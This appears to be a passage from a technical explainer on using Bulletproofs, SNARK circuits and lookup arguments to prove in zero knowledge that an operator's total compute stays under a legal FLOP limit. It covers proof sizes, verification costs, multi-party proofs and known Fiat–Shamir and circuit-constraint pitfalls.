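Everything the operator sends is either a group element or a scalar (a number modulo p), and each takes about 32 bytes.

| Sent by the operator | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and S, committing to the bits and the blinding lists | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| T_1 and T_2, committing to two coefficients | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| t(x), τ and μ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| J and K for each halving round | 4 | 12 | 14 |
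| The last two numbers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total elements | 13 | 21 | 23 |
| Bytes | 416 | 672 | 736 |

A Bulletproof for an n-bit range contains 2·log2(n) + 9 items. The halving rounds contribute 2·log2(n) group elements, and the other nine items are four group elements and five scalars. The count excludes the commitment V because the regulator computes it.

The lists have to divide evenly in every round, so n must be a power of two. A claim counted in single FLOPs needs 87 bits, so it has to use n = 128. The operator can prove the 128-bit range because a group order near 2^252 leaves ample room before a total could wrap around. The proof is 64 bytes longer than it would be if the operator counted in units of 10^9 FLOPs, where 64 bits are enough.

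A simpler method commits to each bit separately and proves that each commitment holds 0 or 1. For a 64-bit number, that takes 257 elements, or about 8 kilobytes, by the formulas Bünz and colleagues give. The best range proofs in use for confidential payments at the time took 3.8 kilobytes. Bünz and colleagues' software produced 64-bit Bulletproofs of 675 bytes, slightly more than their formula gives, partly because each point on the curve it uses takes 32 bytes plus one bit. After the cryptocurrency Monero adopted Bulletproofs in October 2018, the average data per payment fell by about 73 percent, according to Tari Labs.

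### Work for the regulator

The proof is short, but checking it takes time that grows in proportion to n. The final numbers only mean something relative to the folded public elements, and each of the original 2n elements contributes to those. In the example, after rounds with w = 2 and w = 3, the four elements g_1 to g_4 have become

g_1^(1/6) × g_2^(3/2) × g_3^(2/3) × g_4^6.

Each round multiplies the exponent of each element in the second half of the list by that round's challenge, and the exponent of each element in the first half by the challenge's inverse. The exponents change with every proof, so the regulator cannot work out the folded element in advance.

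Folding round by round would take about 4n exponentiations, or 256 for a 64-bit range. The regulator can avoid most of this work because it needs the folded elements only for the last check. It first computes all the exponents, using only arithmetic on ordinary numbers, and then evaluates the whole product at once. Such a product of many elements, each raised to its own power, is called a multi-exponentiation, and some algorithms compute it much faster than doing each exponentiation separately.

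The check against V is a product of the same kind. Both products should equal 1, so the regulator raises one product to a random power, multiplies it by the other, and checks that the result is 1. If either check would fail on its own, the combined check almost certainly fails too. The whole verification is then one multi-exponentiation with 2n + 2·log2(n) + 7 elements. The 2n are the public elements, the 2·log2(n) are the Js and Ks, and the last seven are g, h, V, A, S, T_1 and T_2. The total is 147 elements for a 64-bit range and 277 for a 128-bit one, so the 87-bit claim adds little to the size of the proof but nearly doubles the work of checking it.

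The operator's work also grows in proportion to n. Bünz and colleagues acknowledge that a Bulletproof takes longer to verify than a SNARK. This is hardly a drawback for one claim about one fleet, since checking a 64-bit proof takes a few milliseconds. It matters more when the regulator has to check a range for every accelerator, though combining the proofs helps.

### Replacing the regulator's challenges with a hash

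A live conversation requires both parties to be online, and it convinces only the regulator that chose the challenges. A second auditor would have no reason to trust the transcript, because the two parties could have fabricated it together in the same way as the simulator.

The Fiat–Shamir transformation lets the operator produce the proof without exchanging messages with the regulator. Wherever the regulator would have sent a challenge, the operator computes one by hashing everything up to that point. Hashing the statement, A and S gives y and z. Including T_1 and T_2 in the hash gives x, and including each pair J and K gives the next w. The regulator recomputes the hashes from the finished proof. Since the output of a good hash function is unpredictable, the operator still has to fix each message before it learns the challenge that follows.

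The operator can now make as many private attempts as it likes. In the toy group, where each attempt to cheat has a 2 percent chance of working, it would need about 50 attempts on average. With about 2^252 possible challenges, it has no realistic chance of succeeding by retrying.

The statement that goes into the hash must include the commitment V. If it does not, the operator can make the proof first and choose the commitment afterwards. Suppose it uses the honest lists for 11 but puts 27 in T_1 instead of 26, and the hash again gives x = 5. The inner product is still 17, and the check against V becomes

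17 = 4v − 200 + 27 × 5 + 30 × 25 (modulo 101).

The operator solves this for v and gets 35. It can find the matching random number the same way, publish a commitment to 35 as V, and attach the proof. Every check succeeds, although 35 is outside the range and corresponds to a total of 81 against a limit of 15. The operator can't do this in the interactive protocol because V is fixed before the regulator picks x.

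An operator could use this trick against a compute limit if it makes the commitments itself. It can forge the proof first and then choose its last accelerator's commitment so that V has the value the proof requires. The operator cannot directly choose the resulting slack, but a regulator cannot rely on a proof system that accepts numbers outside the range. If sealed devices signed the commitments earlier, V is already fixed and the operator cannot solve for it.

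Several implementations had this kind of flaw, in part because the Bulletproofs paper had recommended an insecure way of computing the hash, according to *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022), an announcement by the security firm Trail of Bits. The paper's authors corrected the section in April 2022, and most of the affected projects that the firm could reach patched their software. Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023) notes that the mistake had been in the paper for over four years. It also describes a further case, a privacy-focused blockchain on which an attacker could have created tokens without detection. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) surveyed open-source software and found 36 implementations, across 12 proof systems, that hashed too little.

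Similar errors have appeared since. In April 2025 a researcher reported that a Solana blockchain program that checks Bulletproofs range proofs and other proofs left some components out of its hash. An earlier audit had not prevented the error. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) records that operators of most of the network installed a patch within about two days, and that no exploit was known. In June, Solana Foundation (2025) disclosed another omission in the same program.

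Trail of Bits recommends hashing every public value in the statement and every public value that the prover computes along the way. For a compute claim, the statement includes V, the bit length and the public group elements. In *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, a draft specification for the internet's standards community, Orrù and Yun (2026) also hash an identifier for the application, so that nobody can reuse a proof for a different purpose. They recommend adding each message to the hash in the same function call that reads or writes it, which makes it harder to leave one out.

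Bünz and colleagues now advise developers to use an established library for the hashing. This does not remove the problem entirely, because the surrounding software still has to supply the statement being proved. zkSecurity's *Solana Confidential Transfers* (September 2025), an audit of the Solana code, found no serious vulnerabilities in the complete system. But it warned that the range-proof functions would be insecure if another project used them on their own, partly because they rely on the calling code to add some of the public inputs to the hash.

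## What does combining Bulletproofs save when there are many counters?

If nothing guarantees that the committed counters are non-negative, the operator has to prove a range for every accelerator as well as for the slack. With a separate 64-bit Bulletproof of 672 bytes for each, the 16,384 accelerators in the example fleet need about 11 MB of proofs. Aggregation mainly saves space, by replacing them with one proof of about 1.6 kB. Alternatively, the operator can leave the proofs separate and the regulator can save time by checking them together, which is called batch verification.

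### Joining the bit lists

To aggregate m range proofs, the operator writes the bits of all the counters one after another in a single list of n·m entries. For counters of 3 and 5 and a 4-bit range, the list is (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). As before, the operator proves that every entry is 0 or 1. Only the condition that the bits add up to the committed number changes, because there are now m committed numbers.

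Bünz and colleagues give each counter its own power of the challenge z. The first counter's condition has weight z², as in a single proof, the next has weight z³, and so on up to z^(m+1). Where the regulator's check used V^(z²), it now uses

V_1^(z²) × V_2^(z³) × … × V_m^(z^(m+1)),

and the public number δ becomes

δ = (z − z²)·(1 + y + … + y^(nm−1)) − (z³ + z⁴ + … + z^(m+2))·(2^n − 1).

With z = 2 and arithmetic modulo 101, the bits of 3 and 5 contribute 4 × 3 + 8 × 5 = 52. If both counters had the same weight, the check would depend only on their sum, 8, and the operator could use the same bits with commitments to −10 and 18, which also sum to 8. With weights 4 and 8, the committed values contribute −40 + 144 = 104, which is 3 modulo 101 rather than 52, so the check fails. This false pair would pass only if z were 1.

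The operator must fix all its commitments before it learns z. If it knew that z would be 2, it could commit to −7 and 10, which also give 52, and lower its committed total from 8 to 3. The non-interactive version therefore includes every commitment in the hash that produces y and z. Rust Digger's *Aggregated range proof protocol*, the documentation of a widely used Bulletproofs library, specifies this.

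Halving a list of n·m entries down to one takes log2(n·m) rounds, and each round adds two elements to the proof. The other nine elements are the same as in a single proof, so an aggregated proof has 2·log2(n·m) + 9 elements. Doubling the number of counters adds only one round, or 64 bytes. For the example fleet, n·m is 64 × 16,384 = 2^20, so the proof has 49 elements, or 1,568 bytes.

The slack is a 16,385th number, but the library code in Docs.rs' *bulletproofs 4.0.0* accepts only a power of two for m. Padding the list to 32,768 numbers would give a 1,632-byte proof but double the checking work. A separate 672-byte proof for the slack is better because it avoids doubling the work, although it brings the total to 2,240 bytes.

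### The regulator's remaining work

Aggregation hardly reduces the number of group elements the regulator must process. The check uses 2n·m public elements, which is 2,097,152 for this fleet. The 16,384 commitments and the elements of the proof bring the total to about 2.11 million.

The largest aggregate that Bünz and colleagues measured covered 512 ranges of 64 bits. The proof was 1,253 bytes long, and one core of a laptop processor made it in 12.2 seconds and checked it in 0.76 seconds. If these times keep growing in proportion to the number of ranges, the fleet's proof would take about six and a half minutes to make and 24 seconds to check.

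Shorter ranges reduce this work. If the operator counts in units of 10^18 FLOPs, a 16-bit range allows a counter of up to 6.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, more than ten times an equal share of the limit. The number of public elements falls to 524,288. Rounding every counter up adds at most 0.016 percent of the limit to the total, provided the operator commits once for the whole period. With daily commitments, rounding could add up to 6 percent in a year.

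The regulator also needs the commitments, which take 32 bytes each. For the fleet, they total about 0.5 MB, over 300 times the size of the aggregated proof. Bünz and colleagues found that commitments would also be much larger than the aggregated range proof in Provisions, a method for proving that a Bitcoin exchange can repay its customers. For an exchange with 2 million customers, the original proof took almost 18 GB, of which range proofs made up more than 13 GB. Aggregation would reduce the range proofs to less than 2 kB. If the rest of the proof were compressed too, the commitments, one for each customer, would take 62 MB and make up nearly all the remaining data.

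Andrew Poelstra, a co-author of the Bulletproofs paper, said in a talk that an exchange might choose not to aggregate everything because of the verification time. At the 1.5 milliseconds per range in the paper's largest test, verifying one range for each of 2 million customers would take about 50 minutes.

### Checking many proofs at once

To check a Bulletproof, the regulator computes one large product of group elements and confirms that it equals 1. The regulator could multiply the products from two proofs and check the result once, but errors might then cancel. In the small group used earlier (remainders after division by 23), suppose that two false proofs give 2 and 12. Each would fail on its own, but 2 × 12 = 24 leaves remainder 1, so the combined check would pass.

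If the regulator first raises the 2 to a random power, say 3, the combined result is 2^3 × 12 = 96, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the check fails. The regulator uses a new random power for each additional proof. If a batch fails, at least one proof in it is false, and the regulator has to split the batch and check the parts to find out which.

Combining Bulletproofs saves work because every proof uses the same public elements. If g_1 has different exponents in different proofs, the regulator adds the exponents and raises g_1 to the sum once. Of the 147 elements in a 64-bit check, 130 are common to all proofs, so each additional proof adds only 17.

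In a blog post for the Bitcoin company Blockstream, Poelstra reported timings for both methods. An aggregate of eight 64-bit ranges took 10.7 milliseconds to check, against 46.5 for the older proofs that Bulletproofs replaced. Much of this gain comes from the new proof system rather than from aggregation, since a single Bulletproof took 2.3 milliseconds and checking eight separately would take about 18. Batching had a larger effect. In a batch, a thousand single-range proofs took 239 milliseconds, or 0.24 per range, and a thousand aggregates of eight took 588 milliseconds, or 0.074 per range. The gains levelled off at around 64 ranges per aggregate, where each range took under 0.049 milliseconds.

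An operator can combine the two methods by aggregating its counters in groups and letting the regulator batch the resulting proofs. The table applies the paper's timings to the example fleet. The timings come from the same model of processor as the Blockstream figures, slowed to 2 GHz. The last row is the extrapolation given above.

| Counters per proof | Number of proofs | Proof data | Elements in the combined check | Checking time |
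|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 11 MB | 279,000 | 7.4 s |
| 64 | 256 | 270 kB | 32,000 | 1.4 s |
| 512 | 32 | 40 kB | 83,000 | 2.3 s |
| 16,384 | 1 | 1.6 kB | 2,114,000 | 24 s |

One large aggregate is the slowest to check because every bit in it needs its own pair of public elements, while separate proofs all reuse the same 128 elements. Checking time isn't exactly proportional to the number of elements, because the regulator has to calculate exponents for all 1,048,576 bits however the operator groups them.

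Groups of 64 look best for a compute claim. Their proofs take about half as much space as the commitments, which the operator must send anyway, so shrinking the proofs further saves little. Current software should be faster than the table suggests. According to Docs.rs' *bulletproofs 5.0.0*, the library checks 64-bit proofs about twice as fast as the original implementation on processors with suitable vector instructions.

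### Adding the commitments first

If sealed hardware bounds the counters and signs the commitments, the operator can skip the per-counter proofs and give only the 672-byte proof for the slack. Multiplying the 16,384 commitments together also takes the regulator little computation. It is about as much work as raising a few dozen elements to large powers, since each power takes hundreds of multiplications.

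An operator that makes its own commitments needs both the aggregated proof over the counters and the slack proof. The aggregated proof does not involve the limit, so it cannot replace the slack proof. A fleet can exceed 10^26 operations even when every counter is in range.

Committing to each counter separately, rather than only to the total, lets inspectors ask such an operator to open a few commitments and compare the values with the machines' counters. These spot checks are a poor substitute for range proofs, because if one of the 16,384 commitments contains a negative number, an inspector who opens 100 has only a 0.6 percent chance of picking it.

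Signed counters also allow a precaution that takes less computation, in case someone extracts the signing key from one device. The regulator multiplies the commitments in groups of 64, and the operator proves a range for each of the 256 subtotals. A negative counter can then hide at most the work of its own group, which is about 0.4 percent of the fleet's work if the work is evenly spread. Bünz and colleagues measured an aggregate proof of 256 ranges, which was 1,189 bytes long and took 0.39 seconds to check.

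### One proof from several operators

Suppose the 16,384 accelerators belong to four companies with 4,096 each, and no company wants to show its counters to the others. They can still produce a single aggregated proof, because the conditions on each counter involve only that counter's bits. Each company prepares its own part of the list, and a coordinator called the dealer, which may be one of the companies, combines the parts.

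Rust Digger's *API for the aggregated multiparty computation protocol* describes three rounds of messages:

1. Each company sends the commitments to its counters, its bits and its blinding lists. The dealer multiplies the last two kinds to get A and S, hashes everything to get y and z, and sends these challenges back.
2. Each company sends commitments to its own two polynomial coefficients. The dealer multiplies them to get T_1 and T_2 and replies with the challenge x.
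3. Each company sends its part of the lists l and r, along with its share of the three numbers that go with them. The dealer adds the shares, joins the lists and runs the halving argument alone.

The finished proof has 49 elements and looks the same as one from a single operator.

Most of the communication is in the last round, when each company sends two numbers for each of its counters' 262,144 bits, or 16.8 MB. Bünz and colleagues describe an alternative in which the companies fold their own lists. Interleaving the public elements lets each company fold only its own entries together in the early rounds. In each of these rounds, every company sends the dealer two elements, and the dealer combines them and returns the next challenge. After 18 rounds, each company has one number left in each list, and the dealer completes the last two rounds. This reduces what each company sends to about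 1.4 kB besides its commitments, but all the companies have to stay online for many more exchanges.

The dealer sees l and r only after blinding, so it learns nothing about the counters as long as x is not zero and each company answers only once. A second answer with the same blinding numbers would let the dealer work out the secret bits. In the earlier example, the first entry of l was 9 when x was 5, and it would be 11 when x was 6. The difference, 2, is the blinding number. Subtracting 5 × 2 from 9 gives −1, and adding z, which was 2, gives the secret bit, 1.

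The library guards against both problems. The participants' code on Docs.rs stops if it receives a zero challenge, which it treats as a sign of a malicious dealer. It also gives each stage of the protocol its own data type, which the next step uses up, so a program that tries to repeat a step does not compile.

Sources differ on how much the participants have to trust the dealer. *Building bulletproofs*, by the library's developers, de Valence and Yun, says the dealer only has to be trusted not to go offline. Tari University's *Mimblewimble Multiparty Bulletproof UTXO* cautions that the standard implementation doesn't guarantee that the dealer generates the challenges honestly. The security argument in the Bulletproofs paper covers participants that follow the protocol while trying to learn each other's secrets. If the dealer forwarded all the commitments, each company could check the challenges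 by recomputing the hashes.

If one company drops out, the others cannot finish the proof. The dealer's code on Docs.rs returns an error if a message is missing in any round. The dealer cannot leave out the missing part, because A and S already include that company's bits and the challenges depend on both. The remaining companies have to start again with new random numbers, since reusing the old numbers to answer new challenges would reveal their bits. They also have to pad the list with commitments to zero, because 3 × 4,096 is not a power of two. If a company sends a faulty contribution, the finished proof fails, and the dealer can test each contribution to find who sent it.

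Four companies gain little from coordinating to make a joint proof. If each made its own aggregated proof, the four proofs would total 5.8 kB instead of 1.6 kB, but the regulator could verify them as a batch, and a late company would not hold up the others. A joint proof also does not hide which counters belong to which company if each company has signed or registered its commitments.

### A limit on the joint total

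The multi-party protocol proves a separate range for each counter. It does not show that the four companies together stayed under the limit. Anyone can multiply all their commitments to get a commitment to the joint slack, but nobody knows the joint slack itself, so nobody can write out its bits. The companies also can't get those bits by combining the bits of their separate numbers. In binary, for example, 3 is 0011 and 5 is 0101, but their sum is 1000, because adding them produces carries that depend on both numbers.

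One solution is to divide the limit in advance. If each company has a quota of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and proves that its own total is within it, the joint total cannot exceed 10^26. This works with existing software and reveals nothing else. But a company that used 3 × 10^25 operations cannot give this proof, even if the others used far less than their quotas.

If the companies are willing to let the dealer learn their joint total, they can mask their individual totals before adding them. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts from its own. The masks cancel in the sum, so the dealer learns only the joint total. The companies add the random numbers from their commitments in the same way, and the dealer can then use both sums to make an ordinary 672-byte proof of the slack. If there are only two companies,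 either one that learns the joint total can subtract its own to find the other's.

Tari University describes a related two-round method from the cryptocurrency Grin, in which the participants all know the hidden amount but keep their shares of its random number secret. They do this because anyone who knows both the random number and the amount can spend the money. In a compute claim, a dealer who already knows the total learns nothing more from the combined random number.

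If nobody may learn the joint total, the companies need a protocol that computes the bits of the slack, including the carries, while keeping the inputs secret. The Bulletproofs paper left an efficient protocol for such interdependent computations as an open problem. More general methods have appeared since. Ozdemir and Boneh (2022), in *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, turned conventional SNARKs into protocols that let several mutually distrusting parties produce one proof about their combined secrets. Dayama, Patra and colleagues (2022), in *How to prove any NP statement jointly?*, studied the same setting for arbitrary statements, which would include a limit on a joint total.

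## How does a SNARK check the limit by splitting a number into bits?

A SNARK can check a compute limit using the same conditions on the slack's bits that a Bulletproof uses. In a SNARK, these conditions are a few constraints in a longer list, called a circuit. The rest of the circuit can cover other claims, such as how the operator calculated the total.

### The constraints

In the format that many SNARKs use, each constraint multiplies one sum by another and sets the result equal to a third. A sum can include any number of secret values, each multiplied by a fixed number. If b_0 to b_(n−1) are the bits of the slack, the constraints are

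b_i × (b_i − 1) = 0 for each bit, and

b_0 + 2·b_1 + 4·b_2 + … + 2^(n−1)·b_(n−1) = L − T.

That makes n + 1 constraints. Christ and colleagues call the first condition digit validity and the second representativeness, and they describe digit-based range proofs in general as ways of proving both.

Suppose the limit is 12, the total is 5 and the arithmetic is modulo 101. The slack is 7, which is 1 + 2 + 4, so the bits are 1, 1, 1, 0 with the smallest first, and all five constraints hold. If the total is 14, the slack is −2, which is 99 modulo 101. Four bits can represent at most 15, so no choice of bits satisfies all five constraints.

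SNARKs based on elliptic curves usually work modulo a prime of about 255 bits, which leaves plenty of room for a 64-bit slack before numbers wrap around.

### Comparing two secret numbers

Developers often use a ready-made comparison circuit instead of writing these constraints themselves. A common one is LessThan, from the standard library of the circuit language circom. djack reproduces its code in *Confused about circom LessThan implementation*. The circuit adds 2^n to the first number, subtracts the second and splits the result into n + 1 bits. The top bit gives the answer because, as RareSkills explains in a tutorial, it is 1 exactly when the result is at least 2^n, meaning the first number is at least as large as the second.

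With 4-bit numbers and a limit of 12, the circuit splits 16 + 12 − T into five bits:

| Total T | 16 + 12 − T | In binary | Top bit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 10111 | 1 | Yes |
| 12 | 16 | 10000 | 1 | Yes |
| 13 | 15 | 01111 | 0 | No |
| 14 | 14 | 01110 | 0 | No |

LessThan returns the opposite of the top bit, so with these inputs its output shows whether the limit is less than the total. Other constraints can use this output, which helps if the limit is itself secret, such as a confidential quota, or if the circuit should count only jobs above a certain size.

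The slack check has no output, because a false claim leaves the constraints without a solution. A comparison circuit outputs an answer, so the developer has to add a constraint that forces it to be "yes". Without that constraint, the circuit would accept any total. zkSecurity describes forgetting to constrain an output as a common pitfall, especially with comparisons.

The inputs need constraints too. If the circuit doesn't limit T to four bits, the operator can use T = 98. Then 16 + 12 − 98 is −70, which is 31 modulo 101, or 11111 in binary. The top bit is 1, so the circuit accepts 98 as no greater than 12. Trail of Bits (2023) updated Circomspect, its tool for finding errors in circom code, to warn about unconstrained LessThan inputs.

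Comparing two secret 64-bit numbers takes 196 constraints: 66 for the comparison and 65 to check the range of each input. If the limit is public and the total is already bounded, the slack check takes 65 constraints.

When the limit is a fixed number, a circuit can also compare the total with it bit by bit, as the cryptocurrency Zcash does for some fixed bounds. In binary, 12 is 1100. A 4-bit total exceeds 12 only if it has a 1 in both places where 12 has a 1, and also a 1 where 12 has a 0. Working from the left, the circuit tracks whether the total has matched every 1 in the limit so far. While it has, the total must have a 0 wherever the limit has a 0. For the example fleet's limit of 10^17 units (of 10^9 FLOPs each), this takes 77 constraints: 57 for the bits, 19 for the tracking and one for the sum. It also rules out a negative total. Separate 64-bit checks on the slack and the total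 would take 130 constraints.

### Constraints for the whole fleet

One 64-bit check on the fleet's slack takes 65 constraints. If nothing bounds the counters, the operator also needs a 64-bit check on the counter of each of the 16,384 accelerators, which adds 1,064,960 constraints. Adding up the counters needs no further constraints, because the last equation of the slack check can use their sum in place of T.

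These constraints work for any bit length, unlike the halving argument in a Bulletproof, so an operator that counts single FLOPs can use 87 bits and 88 constraints without rounding up to a 128-bit range.

### Opening a commitment inside the circuit

The constraints are useful only if the T in the circuit is the committed number. The direct way to ensure this is to recompute the commitment inside the circuit. The operator supplies T and the randomness used to commit to it as secret values, and the constraints check that they produce the public commitment.

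The range check usually takes far fewer constraints than the rest of the circuit. For example, the Zcash circuit that proves a hidden payment is valid has 98,777 constraints, according to *Spend and output circuits*. Only 64 of them check that the bits of the hidden 64-bit amount are 0 or 1, and hashing takes up most of the rest.

A Pedersen commitment g^x h^r takes many constraints because the circuit has to calculate two large powers. Zcash's method splits the 252-bit random number r into 84 chunks of three bits. Each chunk selects one of eight precomputed curve points, which takes three constraints. Combining the 84 selected points takes 83 additions of six constraints each, so the power of h takes 252 + 498 = 750 constraints. The power of g takes 191, since the committed amount has only 64 bits, and combining the two powers takes six more. The total is 947, plus 252 to check that each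 digit of r is 0 or 1.

These figures apply to a curve whose coordinates are numbers modulo the SNARK's own prime. The ristretto255 group has coordinates modulo a different prime, so a circuit would have to emulate that arithmetic in smaller pieces, which takes many more constraints.

Poseidon is a hash function designed for circuits, and an operator can commit to a counter by hashing it with a random number. Poseidon mixes its inputs by raising numbers to the fifth power, which takes three constraints each time. The version that hashes two numbers calculates 81 fifth powers, so it needs 243 constraints. The older hash functions SHA-256 and BLAKE2s work on individual bits and need over 20,000 constraints. They have had more scrutiny, which is why Zcash's designers chose BLAKE2s over newer hashes that need fewer constraints.

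| Commitment | Constraints to open one | To open 16,384 | Range check's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | 243 | 4.0 million | 21% |
| Pedersen | 1,199 | 19.6 million | 5% |
| SHA-256 | about 27,500 | 451 million | 0.2% |

Poseidon takes fewer constraints than Pedersen to open a single commitment, but for a compute limit the choice depends on whether something already bounds the counters. If signed hardware does, the regulator can multiply the Pedersen commitments together outside the circuit, so the circuit has to open only the product. That takes 1,264 constraints, including the range check. Poseidon hashes cannot be combined in this way, so the circuit would have to open all 16,384 of them, which takes about 4 million constraints. If nothing bounds the counters, the circuit needs every counter anyway, and Poseidon takes about a quarter as many constraints as Pedersen.

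An operator that makes its own commitments could instead hash all its counters into one value. A wider version of Poseidon takes in eight numbers at a time for 405 constraints, so hashing the whole list would need about 830,000 constraints. The range checks would then be the larger part of the circuit, but individual accelerators could no longer sign their own commitments. Poseidon's successor, Poseidon2, uses up to 70 percent fewer constraints in PLONK-type systems, according to its abstract (International Association for Cryptologic Research, 2023).

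### Linking an outside commitment to the circuit

The operator can avoid these openings with a commit-and-prove SNARK, whose proof includes a commitment to some of the circuit's secret values. A second, much smaller proof shows that this commitment and the regulator's commitment contain the same number. The obvious but inefficient alternative, according to Campanelli, Fiore and Gennaro in *Natively Compatible Super-Efficient Lookup Arguments and How to Apply Them*, is to encode the commitment calculation as a circuit.

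The second proof is simple if both commitments use the same g and h. In the small group used earlier (remainders after division by 23, with g = 2 and h = 3), the commitment to the total of 8 was 2. Suppose the SNARK commits to 8 again with random number 1, which gives 2^8 × 3^1 = 768, or 9. Dividing 2 by 9 in this group gives 13. The 8s have cancelled, so 13 is a power of h alone, namely 3^5. The operator only has to prove that it knows the exponent 5:

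1. It picks a random number, say 4, and sends 3^4, which is 12.
2. The regulator sends a challenge, say 2.
3. The operator replies with 4 + 2 × 5 = 14, which acts as 3 because the powers repeat after 11 steps.
4. The regulator checks that 3^3 equals 12 × 13^2. Both leave remainder 4.

If the two totals were different, the quotient would still contain a power of g. Writing it as a power of h would then require the exponent that links g and h, which nobody can feasibly find in a group of realistic size. When the SNARK uses different public elements, as most do, a slightly longer version of this proof works, but both groups should have the same prime order. Otherwise, a number could wrap around in one group but not in the other, and the operator would have to rule that out with further range proofs. It is easier for the accelerators to commit in the SNARK's own group from the start.

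For unbounded counters, the operator can replace 16,384 separate links with one. After the operator has committed to the circuit's values, the regulator picks a random number α, raises each accelerator's commitment to a different power of α, and multiplies the results together. The product is a commitment to a weighted sum of the counters. The circuit calculates the same weighted sum, and the link proves that the two are equal. With counters of 3 and 5 and weights of 1 and 2, the sum is 13. If the operator had used 3 and 4 inside the circuit, the circuit's sum would be 11.

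*Artemis* (2024) uses this kind of random combination to connect outside commitments to PLONK-type circuits. It also adds a commitment to random values so that the combined number reveals nothing. The weighted sum takes about one multiplication per counter, so the fleet's circuit needs about 1.08 million constraints. Opening every Pedersen commitment inside the circuit would bring the total to 20.7 million.

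### The same check in different proof systems

The SNARK's proof system determines the size of the proof and the setup required, but it does not change the bit constraints.

| | Groth16 | PLONK | Hash-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 3 group elements, 192 bytes on Zcash's curve | 7 group elements and 7 scalars, about 560 bytes on the same curve | Usually tens to hundreds of kilobytes |
| Setup | Trusted, new for each circuit | Trusted, reusable up to a maximum circuit size | Transparent |
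| One 64-bit check | 65 constraints | About 127 basic gates | Depends on the size of the prime |

Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, has the smallest proofs of the three. But if the developer writes the limit into the circuit as a constant, a change in the law requires a new setup ceremony. Making L a public input avoids this, because the regulator can supply a new value each time. The developer can handle changes in the fleet's size by building a circuit with room for extra accelerators and setting unused counters to zero.

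PLONK needs only one ceremony, and the operator can use the same parameters for any circuit below the maximum size. Its basic constraint, called a gate, has two inputs and one output, so a long sum now needs extra gates. Joining 64 bits into one number takes 63 gates in addition to the 64 that check the bits. For the whole fleet, the range checks take about 2.1 million gates, and adding up the counters takes another 16,383.

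Many PLONK-type systems reduce this number with custom gates. The OCaml library *octez-libs* includes one for range checks, though according to a comment in its code, using it adds 20 percent to proving time. Tables of permitted values can replace most of the bits (see the next section). Some PLONK-type systems also have a transparent setup, but their proofs are larger or slower to check.

Hash-based systems replace elliptic curves with error-correcting codes and Merkle trees, which use hashes to commit to a large set of data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes these systems as plausibly secure against quantum computers. Many work modulo a prime of only 31 to 64 bits, so a 64-bit slack may have to be split into smaller pieces, called limbs. They also have no built-in group for Pedersen commitments, so hash commitments such as Poseidon suit them better. An operator can shrink a hash-based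 proof by proving in Groth16 that it is valid, but Groth16 requires a trusted setup and relies on elliptic curves.

### A limit built into a proof of training

In the June 2026 design by Peigné and colleagues, the limit check is a tiny part of a proof about the training itself. Before training starts, the operator publishes a hash that commits it to the model's design, the data, the starting weights and claims such as a maximum number of FLOPs. An auditor later picks training steps at random, and the operator proves that it carried them out as declared. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, a SNARK that proves a program ran correctly, produces these proofs and combines them into a single proof of about 200 kilobytes.

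Each step proof carries a running counter F. For step t, the circuit calculates

F(t) = F(t − 1) + (FLOPs in step t)

and checks that F(t) is at most the committed maximum. This takes one addition and one comparison per step. By the count above, an 87-bit comparison needs 88 constraints. Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking a single multiply-and-add takes about 90, and one entry in a large matrix product involves thousands of those.

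The circuit calculates the FLOPs in each step from the declared design instead of reading them from the chips, so the total covers one training run and not the fleet's other work. An operator could try to hide compute by training a larger model than it declared, using more data or running more steps. A larger model would not match the shape of the committed weights. Extra steps would show up in the traffic between machines, which an independent device records. Undeclared data would fail the check that each sample belongs to the committed dataset. If the operator used ten times as much data as it declared, 90 percent of these checks would fail, so two random checks would catch it 99 percent of the time.

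With 1,000 sampled steps, the auditor would almost certainly notice if 1 percent of steps were false, but would probably miss a single false step in a long run. This matters less for a compute limit, since it would be difficult to hide a large amount of compute in one step. The larger uncertainty is whether the design can be built. Peigné and colleagues consider the riskiest milestone to be realistic-scale proofs of backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights.

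The running counter is also public, so the auditor learns the exact total and could compare it with the limit without a proof. The increase from one step to the next gives the FLOPs per step. Anyone who also knows the number of tokens per step could estimate the model's size using the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, although the design otherwise keeps the architecture secret.

Each step's proof could hide the counter by publishing a commitment to F(t) instead of F(t) itself. The circuit would open the previous commitment, add the new FLOPs, check the new total against the limit, and commit to it with fresh randomness. The two Poseidon commitments would add about 486 constraints per step, far fewer than the matrix calculations need. Alternatively, each proof could verify the one before it and pass the counter along as a secret value, so that only the final result is public.

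Sampling makes this harder. The auditor can check whether a public counter rose by a plausible amount between two sampled steps, but if the counter is hidden, the operator would have to prove every addition, including those for steps the auditor did not sample.

The auditor would still learn the number of training steps, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that public information also reveals the number of layers and the model's approximate scale. The committed maximum is public too, so an operator that sets it just above its planned total reveals that total almost exactly. The operator should commit to the legal limit instead.

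## How do lookup arguments check a range several bits at a time?

A lookup argument proves that every number in a committed list appears in a fixed public table. To show that a hidden slack lies between 0 and 2^64 − 1, the operator splits it into four 16-bit limbs and proves that each limb is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 65,535. Four lookups replace the 64 constraints that would check the slack bit by bit. In the basic schemes the operator must also process the whole table, so the method saves work only when there are many numbers to check.

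### Splitting the slack into limbs

If a_0 to a_3 are the limbs, the circuit needs the four lookups and one ordinary constraint:

a_0 + 2^16·a_1 + 2^32·a_2 + 2^48·a_3 = L − T.

In the running example, the slack is 6.2 × 10^16 units of 10^9 FLOPs. Its limbs, smallest first, are 0, 59,411, 17,579 and 220.

The bit method is the same idea with one-bit limbs and a table containing only 0 and 1. It needs no lookup argument because the equation b(b − 1) = 0 tests membership directly. The equivalent equation for a 16-bit limb, a(a − 1)(a − 2)…(a − 65,535) = 0, has 65,536 factors, so using it would take far more work than checking 16 bits.

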